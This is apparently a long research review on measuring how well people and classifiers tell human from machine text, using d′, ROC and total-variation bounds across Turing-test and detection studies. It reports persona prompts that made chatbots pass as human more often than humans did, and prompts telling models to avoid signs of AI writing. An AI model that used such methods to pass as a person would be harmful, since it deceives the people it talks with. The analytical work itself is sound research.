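The winning style has to match the interrogator's idea of a human, which may not resemble the actual witnesses. A machine can also gain by not fitting the interrogator's idea of an AI. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Reversed sensitivity arises when cues like these, whichever they are, lead judges to choose the machine over the human.

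The human witnesses were also trying to convince the interrogator, but nobody had tested five personas for them and given them the best one. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have equalled the machine if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If playing that persona moved the human curve to the right, d′ would rise towards zero without any change in GPT-4.5. The experiment would be cheap to run, and it would show how much of the d′ of −0.87 is due to witnesses talking as they normally do.

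### Two groups, two signs

LLaMA with the persona won 65% of its games on Prolific and 45% among undergraduates, which gives interrogators a d′ of −0.54 on Prolific and +0.18 among undergraduates. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002). The undergraduates' result is still compatible with guessing, since the 95% interval for their d′ runs from about −0.2 to +0.5. Jones and Bergen print a one-sided p of 0.08 for the undergraduates, but the correct value from the counts is 0.17. Their conclusion that interrogators were not significantly better than chance still holds.

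The pooled figure of 56% describes neither group well. The Prolific study alone would suggest that LLaMA seemed more human than the humans did, while the undergraduate study alone would suggest that interrogators did no better than chance at identifying the human, or only slightly better.

The judges weren't the only thing that changed between the two studies:

| | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
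| Average age | 20.9 | 39.1 |
| Human witnesses | Fellow students | Other Prolific participants |
| Reward | Course credit | Payment |
| Local knowledge in the machine's prompt | Current psychology courses | Payment for the study |
| Questions more common in this group | Logic and mathematics | Emotions and taboo subjects |

Students could ask each other about campus life or the latest slang, and Jones and Bergen suggest this common ground helped them. The choice of questions alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies the researchers compared. The persona's age may also matter, though nobody has tested this. The persona was roughly as old as the student witnesses but about 20 years younger than the average Prolific participant. If interrogators imagine a human chat partner as young and informal, middle-aged witnesses who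 write in full sentences will lose to such a persona more often than students will.

All six machines did worse among undergraduates than on Prolific, with d′ higher by 0.3 to 0.8. If the students had only paid closer attention while reading the same cues in the same way, every d′ should have moved further from zero, making GPT-4.5's more negative among students. It was less negative (−0.70 against −1.00). A rise in d′ for every machine fits better with student witnesses who seemed more human, or with student judges who had a more accurate idea of their opponents. The argument isn't conclusive, because GPT-4.5's difference between the groups could be chance.

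Neither explanation can be tested while judges and human witnesses always come from the same group. A test would require Prolific judges to question student witnesses and student judges to question Prolific witnesses.

### A test that followed Turing's instructions

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They argue that earlier researchers had not followed Turing's instructions closely, and they ran a three-player game with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The interrogator correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games (97%), which gives a d′ of about 2.7. This estimate is imprecise because there was only one error, but the 95% interval for accuracy still puts d′ at 1.5 or more.

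To make Turing's original comparison, Temtsin and colleagues also played 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, and interrogators identified the man in 16 of them (43%). A machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man, and GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed. The rate for the man did not differ significantly from chance (50%), and the researchers suggest that later experiments could save time by using chance as the benchmark.

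They consider the usual five-minute limit a serious flaw. Their games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. But game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the persona models later won more than half of their 15-minute games in the American study. The time limit therefore probably does not explain most of the gap between 97% and 27% correct.

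The machine's instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo had to pose as a Canterbury student, use formal language, answer in no more than two sentences and frequently make grammatical errors. By contrast, the persona that won in San Diego was relaxed and slangy, and GPT-4o without a persona also lost about four games in five there. The Canterbury prompt included an instruction to wait before answering. A model can't delay its replies by writing text, so their speed may have given it away unless the software added a delay. Jones and Bergen programmed a delay based on message length.

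The two experiments also used different models, human witnesses and rooms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prompt. Their results don't contradict each other. Turing's rules specify who plays and what the interrogator must decide, but a machine's score still depends heavily on how well someone has prepared it.

### A choice with a false premise

Judges in a forced choice have to name a human even if the pair doesn't contain exactly one. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) used this deliberately. He asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces on remote work, gave them all the same AI chatbot, and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their pieces. Most writers in both groups pasted in at least one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word.

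Then 251 judges compared 1,999 pairs, each with one piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, on randomly assigned sides. Tabach asked them which piece a human had written, without telling them that both writers had used the same tool. The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. A researcher who believed that the warned writers were humans and the unwarned writers were machines would calculate a d′ of 0.15 and report a small but highly significant ability to recognise human writing (p = 0.0002).

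That p-value assumes the 1,999 choices are independent, but they concern only 41 documents by 21 people. Tabach acknowledges that this probably overstates the evidence. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose this person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned writers' share falls to 52.1% (949 of 1,821 choices). Tabach stresses that the effect doesn't disappear, but p is then about 0.07 even if every choice is independent.

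So the judges may have responded to a real difference that the warning caused, or mostly to one person who wrote without help. Either way, the 54% doesn't measure how well people tell humans from machines, because most of the pairs didn't contain one human text and one machine text. If the same judges had rated the pieces one at a time, they could have called both machine-written.

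## When judges fail, are the texts alike or are the differences being missed?

A low d′ can mean that machine texts are nearly like human ones or that judges are missing the differences, because d′ depends on both the texts and the judges. A d′ well above or below zero shows that the texts differ, since nobody can consistently sort texts that are alike. But d′ gives only a minimum for how much they differ as judged, so a value near zero fits either explanation.

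### The smallest difference a result allows

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources of text differ, without reference to any particular judge. Suppose that humans and a machine answer a question with one of three replies, in these invented proportions:

| Reply | Humans | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 40% | 40% |
| "Yeah" | 50% | 20% |
| "Certainly" | 10% | 40% |

The columns differ by 0, 30 and 30 points. TV is half the sum of these differences, which is 30 points, or 0.3. It is 0 when each of two sources produces each text as often as the other does, and 1 when they never produce the same text.

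TV is also the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate that any judge could achieve. A judge who answers "machine" only to "Certainly" calls 90% of the human replies and 60% of the machine replies human. The gap is 30 points, and no other rule does better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit in terms of errors. The two error rates can never add up to less than 1 − TV. In the example they are 10% and 60%, a total of 70%.

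This limits the whole ROC curve, since the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. Even the best possible curve leaves out a triangle in the upper left corner of the plot. Two of its sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that from the full square gives a bound that Chakraborty and colleagues credit to earlier work by Sadasivan and colleagues:

**AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2**

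Solving for TV turns a judge's result into a minimum difference between the texts:

**TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))**

For an AUC of 0.9, the square root is √0.2, or about 0.45, so TV must be at least 0.55. For an AUC of 0.5, the minimum TV is 0. An AUC of 0.5 could come from texts that are exactly alike, or from completely different texts read by a judge who isn't paying attention.

Judges who reliably mistake the model for the human also provide evidence that the two differ. In the three-party test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which can go into the formula as an AUC of 0.73. This implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.26 between the model's conversations and the human witnesses', before allowing for sampling error.

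The bound works in one direction because a judge's impression comes from the text. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) applies a general result from information theory that simplifying content before classifying it can't reduce the smallest achievable error. A reader who reduces an essay to "sounds a bit stiff" may lose a difference between human and machine writing, but can't create one.

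### Short stories and a simple classifier

Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment to find out which differences exist and which ones judges use. The texts came from Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read about a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding and explain what a character was thinking. They kept only correct explanations, so judges couldn't spot the machine by its mistakes. They paired 119 explanations by GPT-4 and 120 by GPT-5 with human explanations of the same stories.

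Each of 3,824 people saw one pair and made one choice. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained its own answers. Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression that compared the two answers on 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition.

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers: reported d′ | Correct | GPT-5's answers: reported d′ | Correct |
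|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, pick the AI's | 1.36 | about 77% | 0.77 | about 65% |
| People, pick the human's | 1.10 | about 72% | 0.27 | about 55% |
| Same model, pick the AI's | 0.79 | about 66% | 2.09 | about 91% |
| Same model, pick the human's | −1.11 | about 28% | 2.01 | about 90% |
| Classifier | – | 98% | – | 93% |

The approximate percentages are calculated from the d′ values, which aren't comparable with those of other studies. Zhao and colleagues computed a d′ for each pair and task from eight verdicts, four for each order of the answers, and averaged over the pairs. With so few verdicts, the usual correction for perfect scores has a large effect. It changes four out of four to 90% and none out of four to 10%, so a judge who made no mistakes would get a d′ of z(90%) − z(10%) = 2.56. GPT-5's values of about 2 are therefore close to the maximum.

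Zhao and colleagues also omitted the division by √2 that a forced choice requires, which makes low values look too high. Their judges scored 0.27 and the Czech readers who got no feedback scored 0.19, but both groups were right about 55% of the time.

Picking the AI's answer from a pair takes the same information as picking the human's, because identifying one identifies the other. People still did about ten points better on GPT-5's answers when they had to pick the AI's. The pairs were identical, so the texts can't explain the gap. Something about looking for a machine changed how people read the answers, or at least how they chose between them.

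The human judges' 55% accuracy guarantees only that the TV between the human and GPT-5 answers is at least 0.05, while the classifier's 93% guarantees that it is at least about 0.6. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they tested the classifier on pairs it hadn't trained on, so 93% may be somewhat too high. But a classifier with 12 features trained on 120 randomly labelled pairs would typically get only about 63% of those pairs right, so memorisation can't account for most of the actual classifier's success.

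Even the classifier gives only a minimum estimate of how much the answers differ. It measured 12 features, which didn't include, for example, the order in which an answer presents its reasons. If it had failed, the answers might still have differed in ways it didn't measure.

### Information present, used and reported

Zhao and colleagues compared three sets of weights for the same 12 features. The classifier's weights show the information present in the texts, measured by how strongly each feature points to a human or an AI. The weights from a second regression, which predicts the judges' choices instead of the true authors, show the information the judges used. The third set shows the information the judges reported using. To get it, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o code each judge's written explanation for the features it mentioned and whether the judge took them as signs of a human or an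 AI.

They then measured how well one set of weights matched another, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that both sets give the features the same relative weights, in the same direction. A negative score means that the judge tended to take informative features as evidence for the wrong conclusion. When the information present was compared with the information used, people scored 0.78 and 0.70 on the two tasks with GPT-4's answers, but only 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5's. GPT-5 as judge scored 0.92 on both.

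A person who gives every feature the right weight will score high but still make many mistakes if they apply the weights erratically. The scores are more useful for showing where people went wrong, and length is the clearest case.

GPT-4's answers were longer than the humans', and people rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than the humans' and differed mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typos. People made little use of these differences and still relied on length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying a rule learned from older chatbots, and frequent chatbot users did drop the rule when picking out the AI's answer.

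People's accuracy therefore probably fell because GPT-5 wrote more like the humans, which also made the classifier's task harder, and because people's best cue stopped working. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed, partly because Zhao and colleagues collected new human answers for the GPT-5 comparison, and a change in how the volunteers wrote would also alter which features separate human answers from machine ones.

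GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI's or the human's, which explains why its d′ was positive on the first task and negative on the second. A researcher who had run only the first task would have concluded that GPT-4 could recognise AI text moderately well.

When people judged GPT-4's answers, their explanations matched their choices fairly well, with scores of 0.64 and 0.62. GPT-5's explanations scored only 0.30, lower than those of people who judged the same pairs, even though its choices were far more accurate. For example, it described detailed answers as typical of AI but treated detail as a sign of a human when choosing. Asking judges what gave the machine away is therefore a poor substitute for analysing their choices.

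People relied on misleading cues before current chatbots existed. When Jakesch and colleagues had people judge online profiles by GPT-2 and GPT-3, participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human author. These cues were poor guides, but participants relied on them so consistently that the researchers could use them to select machine-written profiles that seemed more human than human-written ones. Exaggerating such cues makes a machine's texts less like human writing.

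*A moral Turing test*, a study of written justifications for moral and other choices, found that length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced its judges too. The judges were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

### Six tasks, two kinds of judge

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a much larger study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also compares human judges with trained classifiers. It uses answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks. Three were mainly about language: captioning images, giving a word association and holding a conversation. The other three were naming an image's main colour, listing the objects in it and looking around it, with eye movements recorded or simulated.

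In 72,191 tests, 1,916 people and 10 AI judges decided whether an answer or conversation came from a human or a machine. Most of the AI judges were support vector machines, simple classifiers that look for a boundary between two sets of labelled examples. The following d′ values come from the rates in the study's 2025 preprint, with the human and machine answers that each judge called human given in that order:

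| Task | People | d′ | Trained classifier | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67%, 54% | 0.34 | 72%, 17% | 1.54 |
| Word associations | 58%, 53% | 0.13 | Better than people | – |
| Conversations | 66%, 53% | 0.34 | 65%, 33% | 0.83 |
| Colours | 55%, 39% | 0.40 | Worse than people | – |
| Objects | 53%, 37% | 0.41 | 90%, 28% | 1.86 |
| Eye movements | 63%, 50% | 0.33 | 79%, 20% | 1.65 |

The classifier beat people on five of the six tasks, sometimes with less information. It judged captions without seeing the images, and it judged single sentences while people read whole conversations. Its results on captions imply a total variation distance of at least 0.55 between the human and machine captions (72% minus 17%), while people's verdicts imply a lower bound of only 0.13.

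The eye movements are a clear case of missed information. Zhang and colleagues took eye movements from one image and laid them over another. People judging whether this had been done were right only half the time, while a classifier given only the coordinates of the first ten gaze points was right about 80% of the time.

People and classifiers can also rank machines in opposite orders. BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, was the hardest model for people to recognise but the easiest for the classifier. People judged its conversations with another AI to be human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two humans. Even within one experiment, a claim about which chatbot is most human-like therefore needs to specify the judge.

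Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o do all six tasks. Judges' average accuracy at telling its answers from human ones ranged from 44% to 56%, and the researchers call the answers largely indistinguishable. That may be true for the judges, although 44% could also mean that they noticed differences but mislabeled which answers were human. The answers may still have differed, since a classifier often found differences in the other models' answers that people had missed.

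### What questions add

A reader who can't ask questions can judge only from what the text contains. To measure this disadvantage, Rathi and colleagues took 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 games, half with human witnesses, and had 109 students read 50 each. The original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of the games, but the readers were right only 48.6% of the time. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time and real humans 58.2% of the time, which gives a d′ of −0.57.

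Both groups read the same words, so differences in the text can't explain the drop. The interrogators also saw how quickly each reply arrived and knew what each of their questions was meant to find out. But they were volunteers recruited through social media, while the readers were students taking part for course credit, so some of the drop may be due to differences between the judges rather than the readers' inability to ask their own questions.

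The transcripts contained information that the readers missed. Rathi and colleagues ran a statistical detector on them. It checks whether a message is more predictable to a language model than slightly altered versions of it, which is more often true of machine text. The detector classified 69% of the transcripts correctly, more than the original interrogators did. Rathi and colleagues chose its cut-off using the same 500 transcripts, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

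Questions can also change the texts. Zhang and colleagues ran a live version of their conversation test, in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app, and every judge identified the machine. There were ten conversations, according to *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the journal version of 26 October. Ten correct choices out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%, but these judges clearly did better than people who only read finished conversations.

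Some of the judges' questions produced answers no human would give. When asked about politics or how to kill someone, the model might reply that it was an AI program and couldn't help. Judges also asked about family and feelings, and differences in the length and timing of replies may have helped them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, judges were no longer perfect in 188 new trials, though they identified the machine more often in longer conversations.

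For a live chat, then, TV itself depends on the interrogator, since one question about a forbidden topic can separate two witnesses completely.

### Does it matter what a trained classifier can find?

A classifier learns from labelled examples, often written by the same models it will later have to recognise. Nobody reading a dating profile has had that training, so one could object that a classifier's success has no bearing on whether a machine can deceive people.

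A fraudulent message that fools nearly everyone who receives it is no less deceptive because a program they don't have could detect it. To learn how many people would be fooled, researchers should test people, with the time, tools and suspicions they would normally have.

But the objection doesn't show that an ordinary reader couldn't have noticed the differences. Zhao and colleagues chose their 12 features from the things judges mentioned in their explanations, and anyone can see typos and punctuation. GPT-5 received no labelled pairs and still chose correctly about 90% of the time. Recognising its own style may have helped, but GPT-4 had the same opportunity and did badly.

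Zhang and colleagues tested part of the objection by giving people and classifiers the same small number of labelled examples, 40 in the case of captions. People then did better than the classifier on captions and colours, and about equally well on conversations. The classifier still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements. For captions, the classifier's earlier lead seems to have come largely from training, which supports the objection. Training explains much less of the gap for eye movements.

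A classifier may also learn patterns specific to the models it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers on models left out of training, the classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse than people on conversations. A website's detector may therefore not recognise text from newer chatbots.

People can also learn from labelled examples, though not always quickly. Feedback clearly helped the Czech readers but brought no significant improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A claim that people can't recognise a machine is therefore less durable than a claim that its texts match human ones, because the first can become false as soon as someone publishes a reliable cue, at least until the machine's developers remove that cue.

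### Matching the observer to the claim

Helm and colleagues define "undetectable" relative to an observer. Their definition depends on the kind of content, the humans who serve as the comparison, the share of machine content, the weight given to each kind of mistake, how the content is measured and which classifiers are allowed. A machine is undetectable in that setting if the best allowed classifier does hardly any better than guessing based only on the share of machine content. The same machine may be detectable if any of these details changes.

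The choice of observer follows from what the claim is meant to establish:

| Claim | Suitable observer |
|---|---|
| The machine fools people who read a message once | Ordinary readers, who can't ask questions |
| The machine survives questioning | Interrogators who choose their own questions and have a reason to try hard |
| Careful people can't learn to recognise it | Judges with practice and feedback, tested on new texts |
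| A website can't filter out its texts | The best available detector, tested on new texts and models at an acceptable rate of false accusations |
| Its texts are like human texts | The strongest people and classifiers available, with results that set a minimum on TV |

The last claim is the hardest to support, because every observer might have missed something. It also depends on how much text the observer gets. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account, where a detector can combine many posts. If human and machine posts differ at all, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the number of independent posts grows.

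Suppose a judge's evidence from one post follows a bell curve for human posts and another of equal spread for machine posts, with means 0.25 standard deviations apart (d′ = 0.25). The AUC is 0.57, and most experimenters would report that the judge could barely tell the posts apart. Adding up the evidence from 50 independent posts by the same author multiplies d′ by √50, to 1.77, and raises the AUC to 0.89. Real posts by one author share habits and topics, so the gain would be smaller, but a machine that passes for human in one post may still be easy to recognise from the many posts on its account.

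## How much do judges differ, and what does averaging hide?

Most studies of people judging machine text publish one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for the whole panel. If the judges differ, the d′ calculated from these pooled rates is usually lower than a typical judge's. Readers also can't tell from it whether a few judges are excellent.

### Pooling lowers d′

Suppose that two judges have the same sensitivity but opposite leanings, and that each sees equal numbers of humans and machines:

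| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans called human | 50% | 93% | 72% |
| Machines called human | 7% | 50% | 28% |
| c | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 |

The two judges fall at different points on the same ROC curve. Averaging their hit and false-alarm rates gives the midpoint of the straight line between those points, which lies below the curve. The pooled rates therefore match those of a less sensitive judge.

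In a large crowd, suppose that everyone has the same d′ but that their cut-offs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. A randomly chosen judge answers "human" when the evidence exceeds that judge's cut-off. The evidence has a variance of 1 and the cut-off a variance of s², so the difference between them has a variance of 1 + s². This gives:

**pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)**

A spread of 0.5 in the cut-offs lowers the pooled d′ by 11%, and a spread of 1 lowers it by 29%. Recruiting more judges doesn't help, because the new ones differ just as much. The absolute loss is small when d′ is low. If the cut-offs in the 2024 experiment had a spread of 0.5, GPT-4's pooled d′ of 0.34 would correspond to 0.38 for a typical interrogator.

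Pooling can also make judges appear sensitive when none of them are. Suppose half the judges label 80% of both human and machine texts "human", and the other half label 40% of both "human", so no judge can tell the difference. If the lenient half get 80% of the human texts and only 20% of the machine texts, the pooled rate of "human" labels is 72% for human texts and 48% for machine texts, which gives a d′ of 0.63. Assigning texts to judges at random prevents this, but not the loss of sensitivity in the first example.

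### How far apart are ordinary judges?

To measure a judge's d′, researchers need many verdicts from that judge. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, collected 96 verdicts from each of 187 American adults under 35. The texts were news items of about 50 words. Half came from social media accounts and blogs, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Participants judged 61% of the human texts and 47% of the machine texts to be human, which gives a pooled d′ of 0.35. Their individual d′ values averaged slightly higher, at 0.40, as expected from the formula.

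The judges' d′ values had a standard deviation of 0.56. Some of that is luck, because equally able judges would also get different scores on 96 texts. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.26, and subtracting the variances leaves about √(0.56² − 0.26²) = 0.50 for real differences between judges. That is larger than the gap between the average judge and guessing. Everyone in the top tenth had a d′ above 1 and was right more than 70% of the time, though some of them were probably also lucky.

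Chein and colleagues looked for traits that go with high sensitivity. Empathy made no difference. The clearest predictor was reasoning ability, which they measured with nine pattern puzzles. Someone who solved eight would be expected to have a d′ about 0.36 higher than someone who solved four. They call this a strong relationship, but the published figures imply a correlation of only about 0.3, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variance unexplained. Effort may explain part of the link, since participants who concentrate will do better at both tasks.

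Heavy users of smartphones and social media called more of the AI texts human (p = 0.014). Chein and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI content online makes it seem more human. But heavy use was not significantly linked to d′ (p = 0.083), and heavy users could also be calling more texts human, regardless of who wrote them. Comparing how often heavy and light users called the human texts human would help distinguish the two explanations.

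A judge's d′ also depends on the material. The average was 0.54 for general news and 0.21 for science news. The same participants chose the human comment from pairs of social media comments 78% of the time. The comments must have been easier to tell apart than the news, because a d′ of 0.40 predicts only 61% correct even when judges see two items side by side.

### Five judges who were nearly always right

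The best judges in Russell and colleagues' study were far better than one would guess from these averages. The nine freelancers read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers earned $2 an article, had to write a paragraph explaining each verdict, and received no feedback on which verdicts were right.

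On the first 60 articles, the four judges who didn't use language models for writing called 48% of the human articles and 43% of the machine articles human. The five who often used them for writing called 97% of the human articles and 7% of the machine articles human. Pooling all nine judges would give a d′ of 1.4, which doesn't describe any of them.

The five frequent users then labelled another 240 articles. The machine articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with its text paraphrased, and from OpenAI's o1-pro, with and without instructions to avoid the signs of AI writing that these same judges had listed. Over all 300 articles their results were:

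| Judge | Human articles called human | Machine articles called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 3% | 3.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 98% | 41% | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 94% | 3% | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 99% | 7% | 3.7 | −0.4 |

Judge 3 caught only 59% of the machine articles and judge 2 caught 88%, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell machine articles from human ones, was about the same. Judge 3 was much more reluctant to label an article machine-written. Judge 3's 59% also combines two very different results: 84 of the 90 machine articles in the first three batches, but only 5 of the 60 by o1-pro. This judge had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

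The majority vote of the five judges was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a piece written by o1-pro. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, we would expect one or two such errors, so their mistakes overlapped very little. Voting would not have helped if all five had the same blind spot, but Russell and colleagues found that they looked for different things, such as stock vocabulary, invented names or quotations in which every expert sounds the same.

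### Could such judges be hiding in a crowd?

If 5 people in a crowd of 100 were as good as Russell and colleagues' frequent users were on the first batch, and the other 95 guessed, the crowd would be right 52% of the time and its pooled d′ would be 0.11. Yan and colleagues found almost the same d′, 0.12, when people judged their online teammates.

Yan and colleagues reject this possibility for their own data. They calculated d′ for each participant, found a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.70, and concluded that detection was uniformly poor. But each participant judged only two teammates. For someone with one human and one AI teammate, d′ can take only three values after the usual correction: 1.35 for two correct verdicts, 0 for one and −1.35 for none. An expert would score 1.35, but so would a quarter of guessers. If 5% of a crowd of guessers were replaced by experts, the share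 with the top score would rise from 25% to 29%, too small a change to notice. Sensitivity can't be measured at all for individual participants whose teammates were both human or both AI.

The same problem makes it harder to find traits that predict sensitivity. Yan and colleagues report a nonsignificant correlation of 0.075 between AI literacy and d′. If people's real sensitivities vary as much as in Chein and colleagues' experiment, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to less than 0.1 when each person gives two verdicts. So the result is weak evidence that knowledge of AI doesn't help.

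### When does experience with AI help?

Two other studies are harder to dismiss. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with short answers, people who reported frequent chatbot use did better on only one of the four tasks, identifying GPT-5's answer as the AI's. Each person made a single choice, but the comparison between groups is still informative because more than 3,800 people took part. Milička and colleagues found no effect of AI use among their Czech readers, with or without feedback (p = 0.40 and p = 0.78).

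The kind of use probably matters. Russell and colleagues' frequent users wrote and edited with language models, and one edited model output every day. The unsuccessful group included people who used them only for other purposes. A questionnaire that measures only how often people use AI would put a copy editor in the same category as someone who asks for recipes equally often.

Specific knowledge may matter more than hours of use. Czech readers who got no feedback did better the more they agreed that AI writes grammatically correct text. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale raised their odds of being right by 26% (p < 0.001). The unsuccessful judges in Russell and colleagues' study instead took correct grammar as a sign of a human author.

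The tasks differed too. A whole article gives a judge many more chances to spot a pattern than a Czech passage of about 100 words, and writing a paragraph about every verdict forces the judge to read closely. The frequent users were also unusual. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding judge among their first five, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, but they had professional experience with language as well as with AI. The study shows that such judges exist, but it can't show how common they are or that using ChatGPT would turn an ordinary reader into one.

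### What feedback changes

The Czech experiment shows that people can learn some of the skill in one session. It gave a random half of its participants feedback after each of 17 pairs of passages. Those without feedback did not improve as they went on. For those with feedback, the odds of a correct choice rose by about 5% with each trial. Given their average accuracy of 65%, that means accuracy rose from roughly 53% at the start to 75% at the end.

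This was a gain in sensitivity, because a tendency to answer "human" can't affect a forced choice. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether feedback would also change that tendency when people judge single texts.

The participants seem to have improved by relying less on bad cues. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.8 times as high when they found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4. Participants without feedback also did worse when the machine's passage was livelier or more spontaneous than the human's, which suggests that they expected AI to write stiffly. These effects were smaller and not significant among participants who got feedback.

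A few people without feedback were wrong on most pairs. With 17 pairs, about one guesser in 40 would get four or fewer right by chance, so some may have been guessing. But nobody in the feedback group did so badly, and Milička and colleagues think these participants were following a mistaken rule. If so, their sensitivity was reversed, and the average hid them as much as it can hide experts. If half the judges in a group have a d′ of 1 and half have a d′ of −1, the pooled value is 0.

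### "Skeptics" and "Believers"

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, tried to sort judges into types. They asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments on two sliders, from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". A clustering program divided participants into "Skeptics", who rated everything low, and "Believers", who rated everything high.

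These labels describe which way each group leaned, since both groups treated human and machine texts alike. They probably don't describe two kinds of people, because the method divides any set of people into at least two groups, even if their leanings vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. The 2,318 judgments average 2.2 per person, yet Loth and colleagues write that everyone rated at least five fragments. If the average was about two, one odd text could have put a person in either group.

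About 98% of the fragments were machine-made, so a Skeptic who answered "machine" every time would be right about 98% of the time and look like an excellent detector. Loth and colleagues report that people who called themselves familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (r = 0.35), but this could simply mean that they answer "machine" more often. The claim that participants could not tell human from machine text is also weak. If 2% of the judgments concerned human texts, there were only about 46 such judgments, too few to rule out a d′ of 0.3.

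### One model for judges and texts

Researchers can estimate leaning and sensitivity together, along with how much judges vary in each, by fitting a single regression to all the individual verdicts. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* is a tutorial that builds such models step by step: the 2017 tutorial starts from the hand calculation of d′ and c and shows that a probit regression, which predicts the z value of a probability, gives the same numbers. For judge j and text t, the model is:

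**z(probability of answering "human") = (a + a_j) + (b + b_j) · x + w_t**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | +½ if a human wrote the text, −½ if a machine did |
| a | The typical judge's leaning towards "human", equal to −c |
| a_j | How much more or less judge j leans towards "human" |
| b | The typical judge's d′ |
| b_j | How far judge j's d′ is above or below b |
| w_t | How much more or less human text t seems than other texts of its kind |

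For a typical judge and text, setting x to +½ and then to −½ recovers the two equations used to derive the formulas for d′ and c. In the example with the strict and lenient judges, a_j would capture the difference between them, and b would stay at 1.5.

The terms a_j, b_j and w_t are random effects, so the model treats each set of terms as a sample from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a meta-analysis of experiments on logical reasoning, describes this as a compromise between treating all participants as the same and treating each as unique. The model pulls an extreme judge's estimate towards the average, and pulls it further when that judge has given fewer verdicts. For example, if judges have an average d′ of 0.40 with a real spread of 0.50, and one judge's measured d′ is 1.5, the model would estimate that judge's d′ at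 about 0.9 if the measurement came from 20 verdicts and about 1.4 if it came from 200.

The term for texts, w_t, matters because judges see only a small sample of what people and machines write. If w_t has a spread of 0.5 and a study uses 15 human and 15 machine texts, the choice of texts alone makes the estimated d′ uncertain by about ±0.36, however many judges read them. A regression without w_t would leave out this uncertainty, making its interval far too narrow. In a live chat, each conversation happens only once, so w_t would have to represent the witness, who can play several games.

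Adding terms to the model can compare groups. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses the same kind of model for 200 students with and without dyslexia. A term for group shows whether the groups differ in criterion, and a term for group multiplied by x shows whether they differ in sensitivity. The same two terms would separate frequent chatbot users' bias from their ability.

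The model assumes that judges' sensitivities follow a bell curve, which is wrong for a group with a few experts and many guessers. It would pull the experts' estimated sensitivities towards everyone else's, so researchers should also plot each judge's results.

### How many verdicts does each judge need?

The answer depends on whether the aim is to grade individuals or to describe the group. The table assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts, judges with little sensitivity or leaning, and a real spread in d′ of 0.50:

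| Verdicts per judge | Standard error of one judge's d′ | Standard error of one judge's c | Share of the variance in measured d′ that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 61% |
| 96 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 79% |
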